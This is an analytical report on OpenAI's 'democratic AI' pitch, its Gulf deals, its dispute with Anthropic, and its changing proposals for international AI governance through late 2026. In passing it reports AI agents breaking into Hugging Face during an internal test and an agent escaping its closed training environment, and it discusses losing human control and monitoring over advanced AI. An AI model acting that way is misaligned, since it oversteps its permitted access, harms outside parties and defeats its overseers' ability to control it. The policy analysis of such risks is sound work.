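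Whether the project counts as democratic AI is much more doubtful. MEA Tech Watch notes that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch place the UAE among the world's worst countries for political rights. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI's third principle was that governments should not use AI to control their citizens, but OpenAI's announcement of a "democratically powered AI network" contains no condition on surveillance or censorship.

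The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* asks whether ChatGPT would discuss dissent, religion and minority rights the same way in every partner country, and finds no clear limits in OpenAI's documents. Lehane had said only that there would be no "cookie-cutter, one-size-fits-all approach". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that OpenAI's partners are governments, whereas human rights belong to people. Sherwood News made a similar point about OpenAI offering "democratic AI rails" while the Gulf monarchies were among the interested customers. Some China hawks separately objected that the Gulf projects endangered national security. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States".

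OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended working with non-democratic governments by arguing that it could make them more liberal. "There's a bet that you make that engagement is better than containment," he said in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, and admitted that such bets sometimes fail. Critics answered that Americans had said the same about trade with China twenty years earlier. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, published a defence that does not depend on reform: if the United States turned the Gulf states away for being undemocratic, China would quickly take its place.

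The second defence is stronger, because it requires only that the Emiratis could turn to another supplier. But it justifies American AI rather than democratic AI. Kwon's argument would justify the "democratic" label if the UAE became freer, but OpenAI has not announced any reforms it expects or any point at which it would leave. In a separate statement on security, OpenAI said that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". In practice, then, OpenAI relied on Washington's approval where it might have used a test of democracy.

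In the op-ed, Altman had worried about hackers but overlooked the risk that war posed to data centres. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters in September that the Emiratis were revising the plan for the 5 GW campus. The Emiratis would probably spread later phases across the country, and were considering air defences and underground sites. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

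OpenAI stayed in the Gulf despite the war. In November 2026 Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements to use AI in areas ranging from government permits to the investments of the sovereign fund Mubadala, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) also lists schooling. Funds in the region were also discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, reported Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If they invest, OpenAI will depend on money from a government whose use of AI it is supposed to improve, which will make it harder to object to what that government does.

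### The dispute with Anthropic

Altman and Dario Amodei agree that democracies should lead, and both want to keep advanced chips from China. In March 2025 Lehane suggested widening the export controls to more kinds of chips and to the parts used to make them. To keep democracies ahead, Altman would focus on spreading American AI to friendly countries, while Amodei would first make sure that China cannot get the hardware.

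Lehane and Amodei drew different lessons from R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained cheaply and released in January 2025. Lehane took it as proof that the American lead was narrow and that the United States had to win foreign users quickly. Amodei argued in an essay that month that strict export controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips", as quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. He saw R1's low cost as no reason to relax them, because a company that trains more efficiently gets more out of every additional chip. He thought the controls would determine whether the most powerful AI existed only in the United States and its allies or in China as well.

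Each company's view serves its business interests. OpenAI gains customers in every country that Washington approves, and some of those countries invest in its data centres. Anthropic gains if powerful hardware stays scarce and only a few trusted laboratories can develop the most advanced AI, because caution then becomes a selling point and rivals find its models harder to copy. The Next Web notes that observers have made the contrast somewhat starker.

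Axios reported that in July 2026, after Moonshot showed its open-weight Kimi K3, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not for a blanket ban on open-weight models. OpenAI's position on open models was less clear. Axios listed it among the companies that signed an Nvidia-organised letter supporting American open-weight AI, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not among them.

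Chinese progress since 2025 does not settle the argument. Chinese laboratories have come within months of the frontier despite the controls, which counts against Amodei's position, but with more chips they might have caught up or taken the lead. If distillation explains much of their progress, chip controls cannot be enough by themselves, and Altman's plan for wide distribution has a drawback that he did not mention in 2024. The two views conflict most directly over chips in third countries, which Chinese companies might buy through intermediaries or rent remotely. The rules for the Abu Dhabi campus are meant to prevent both, but their success depends on how well the two governments enforce them. OpenAI has since given export controls less prominence. Its June 2026 agenda does not list them among its priorities, though OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

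## How did the proposed international body change by the end of 2026?

In 2025 OpenAI worked mostly on the op-ed's first three measures. In May 2026 it returned to the fourth (common safety norms and an international body to support them) and revised the idea several times before the end of the year.

### A body with China, then a forum for countries that follow the rules

In May OpenAI supported a US-led global governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. This was a large change from the op-ed, in which Altman offered China dialogue but not membership. It was unclear why Beijing would join a body led by its main rival.

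Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before public release. CAISI's role would be to evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

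OpenAI also wanted yearly independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a legal duty to secure unreleased model weights. These proposals were considerably stricter than those in the op-ed. But thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested a model was too dangerous to release.

In the blueprint's short international part, OpenAI proposed that "democratic nations" develop compatible safety rules. The network of AI safety institutes would work out shared ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI hoped the network could eventually help governments check whether others were keeping to agreed safeguards. The company also asked for stronger export controls, which its policy agenda of the same month had not listed.

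In mid-June Altman attended the G7 summit in France, a meeting of seven large democracies. On 17 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

The Financial Times published Altman's own design on 1 July, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran it in Arabic. Altman (2026), in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, proposed a US-led forum of government representatives and independent experts, perhaps starting with the G7 countries. It would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of what AI systems can do. Countries would become members by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification in return for reliable access to advanced systems. Altman thought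 the forum could also govern the AI companies themselves and protect them from "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (English text quoted in Wright, 2026, *America First*).

This gave the coalition the membership test it had lacked in 2024. Like OpenAI's 2025 test for commitment to democratic AI, the test depends on what a country does. In principle even China could pass it, though Altman did not mention China. The forum would also have a penalty, the loss of access to advanced systems.

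A country that lost access could run a Chinese open-weight model instead, which weakens the penalty. Members would also have to trust Washington, which could cut off their access even if they followed every rule of the forum. A few weeks before Altman's article, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to block all "foreign persons" from its new Fable 5 model. With little time to comply, Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone until the end of June.

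Wright also reports that Altman was in early talks with the Trump administration about a 5 percent public stake in OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion, on condition that its competitors made similar deals. If the US government owned part of these companies, it would have a financial interest in how strictly a body it led audited them.

### Three proposals in September

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that would apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems. OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane said the company had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Internationally, he wanted compatible ways to measure capabilities and to decide "when and how development should slow or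 stop". In his op-ed, Altman had not raised the possibility of stopping development. Lehane thought the United States needed credible rules at home before it could lead abroad.

OpenAI set out the international part on 21 September. It asked the United States to lead an effort on technical standards that would build on the safety institutes of ten other countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

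- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do by themselves inside a company
- which automated research should trigger immediate review by a human
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI worried that people might lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood. It cited a July incident as a preview of the danger. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added that recursive self-improvement had not directly caused the break-in.

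OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. A country could therefore ignore the international standards without breaking any agreement. This is consistent with the June blueprint, which made evaluation before release compulsory under American law. Of the three models in the op-ed, the plan most resembles the network of safety institutes, but it lacks the investment fund that was supposed to attract members.

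Two days later Altman spoke to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two main dangers he saw were that people would lose control of the future to AI and that AI would concentrate power in too few hands. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify that others were complying.

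Altman also told the council that competition was no reason for rash decisions. "Nor do we believe we are locked in a race" that prevents restraint, he said, adding that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for slower progress. These releases do not prove that the companies were racing, because they may have finished and tested the models long before. But Altman's statement is hard to reconcile with the op-ed's argument for staying ahead of rivals.

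### The November proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

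According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so companies would limit intelligence by agreeing on a minimum perplexity.

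Perplexity is convenient for setting a limit because it is a single number that falls as models improve. But it depends on the text used, so companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Two models with the same score can also differ in what they do once they have tools, further training or more time to reason. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure. Someone would have to find the score at which monitoring begins to fail, preferably before a company builds a model that reaches it.

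Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the post to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, since Altman runs one of the companies responsible for the progress. OpenAI answers that a cautious company falls behind if its rivals don't follow. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

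Dario Amodei made a more concrete but narrower commitment the same day. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A company can impose these waits on itself, whereas the limits in Altman and Brockman's proposal need agreement among competitors. Altman had said in a September interview that AI companies would need antitrust exemptions even to discuss slowing down together.

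### From licences to standards

The main versions of the proposal since 2023 differ in these ways:

| Version | Members | China's place | Function | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | An international authority, with no list of members | Altman wanted it to help shape safety rules | Inspect, audit and test the most powerful systems | Could restrict deployment |
| **July 2024** | "Like-minded countries" | Outside, but in dialogue | Keep democratic AI ahead and set safety norms | Unspecified; access to chips and a fund as inducements |
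| **July 2026** | Countries that follow the forum's rules, perhaps starting with the G7 | Not mentioned | Set standards, analyse risks and give access to AI | Audits and certification; access depends on compliance |
| **September 2026** | The United States and the safety institutes of ten named countries | Not among the ten | Write technical standards for measurement, oversight and incident reports | None, unless governments adopt the standards as law |
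| **November 2026** | AI companies | Depends on whether Chinese companies join | Limit how far AI may exceed people | No inspector or penalty named |

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, but by September 2026 OpenAI had expressly ruled out licences in its international plan. One reasonable argument for the change is that governments are more likely to accept standards that leave their authority intact. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries already share technical standards on those terms. Another is that licensing can protect established companies from new competitors, which Altman told the Security Council standards should not do.

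Still, the change leaves nobody able to make companies do everything Altman thinks they should. His condition at the UN, that nobody should train a model without a strong case for human control, is the kind of condition a licensing agency enforces. The November proposal would also require someone to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough to pass a threshold. The limit is voluntary if the company judges for itself, but an outside body that could refuse would have much the same power as the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

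### From authoritarian rule to loss of control

In the op-ed, Altman warned about authoritarian governments taking the lead in AI. By late 2026 he spoke more about people losing control to AI itself, whoever built it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the November post's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its makers' goals, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

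This was partly a return to his position in 2023, when he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they also wanted the public to decide the limits of such systems democratically. According to The Next Web, Altman was still making his older argument in July 2026, presenting AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians. At the UN, though, he said that no person, company "or country" should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, a principle that applies to the United States as much as to China.

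Excluding China makes sense if the danger is a Chinese lead. But if the danger is that any sufficiently powerful system might escape human control, a coalition without China cannot prevent the disaster, because a Chinese company could build the system. OpenAI supported Chinese membership in May, but based its September plan on institutes in countries other than China. OpenAI may have intended to start with friendly governments and add China later.

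### How governments responded

President Trump rejected international control of AI the day before Altman spoke at the UN, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" for AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would watch the technology instead. Any government could refuse OpenAI's standards, so Trump's objection does not strictly rule them out. But OpenAI had asked the United States to lead the effort, and Trump showed no wish to do so.

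Trump did sign a "superintelligence accord" with AI executives, including Brockman. A Vanity Fair interviewer described it to Altman as an agreement for companies to regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* that Altman called it "much better than nothing" but conceded that in some sense it "has no real power". He expected companies to put some pressure on one another to keep to it, but thought more would be necessary.

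Washington was more willing to deal with Beijing directly. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes tentative American outreach to China in September, including a possible hotline. A hotline could stop an AI incident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds. Altman thought the two governments could go further and agree on safety standards, with a way to check each other's compliance. He attended the White House dinner for President Xi Jinping that month but not the substantive talks.

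Other leaders wanted to depend less on both powers. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that countries pool money and compute to develop advanced open-source models together. If they succeeded, they would have less reason to join a US-led forum to gain access. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral system with independent oversight to manage AI risks. The UN had already created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss rules, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

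On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7, so Burnham's plan would include it from the start. The terms may be weaker as a result, since more governments would have to agree to them.

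### Why training runs are hard to inspect

All these plans need a way to tell whether a country or company is keeping its word. Altman cited the IAEA again in July, but nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they count a physical material. The agency's safeguards are designed to detect whether a state has diverted about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly what a first bomb might require. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal containers and look for traces left by enrichment.

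Wright argues that AI is harder to oversee because its development happens in cyberspace, while aircraft and enrichment plants stand in the open, but this is only partly right. Inspectors could probably estimate how much compute a country has, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide and most advanced chips come from a few companies. It would be harder to find out what the chips are doing. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within a day, and the two look much alike from outside the building.

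Developers are also learning to train better models with fewer chips, so a compute threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. And a company can copy a finished model to another site far more easily than anyone can move an enrichment plant.

To learn more, inspectors would need to examine code, training records or the model itself. Altman wanted to protect these secrets from theft in 2024, and neither Washington nor Beijing would willingly show them to the other. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this problem for American companies through assessors certified by CAISI and protection for employees who report violations, but it has no similar measures for Chinese companies if their government refuses to cooperate.

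Inspectors would need even closer access under the later proposals. To apply OpenAI's September standards, they would have to know how much of a company's research its AI systems do by themselves, which they could not learn from satellite images or electricity bills. The November limits would require someone to test each company's strongest model. A company could cheat by presenting a weaker one, and the inspectors would notice only if they already knew about every large training run.
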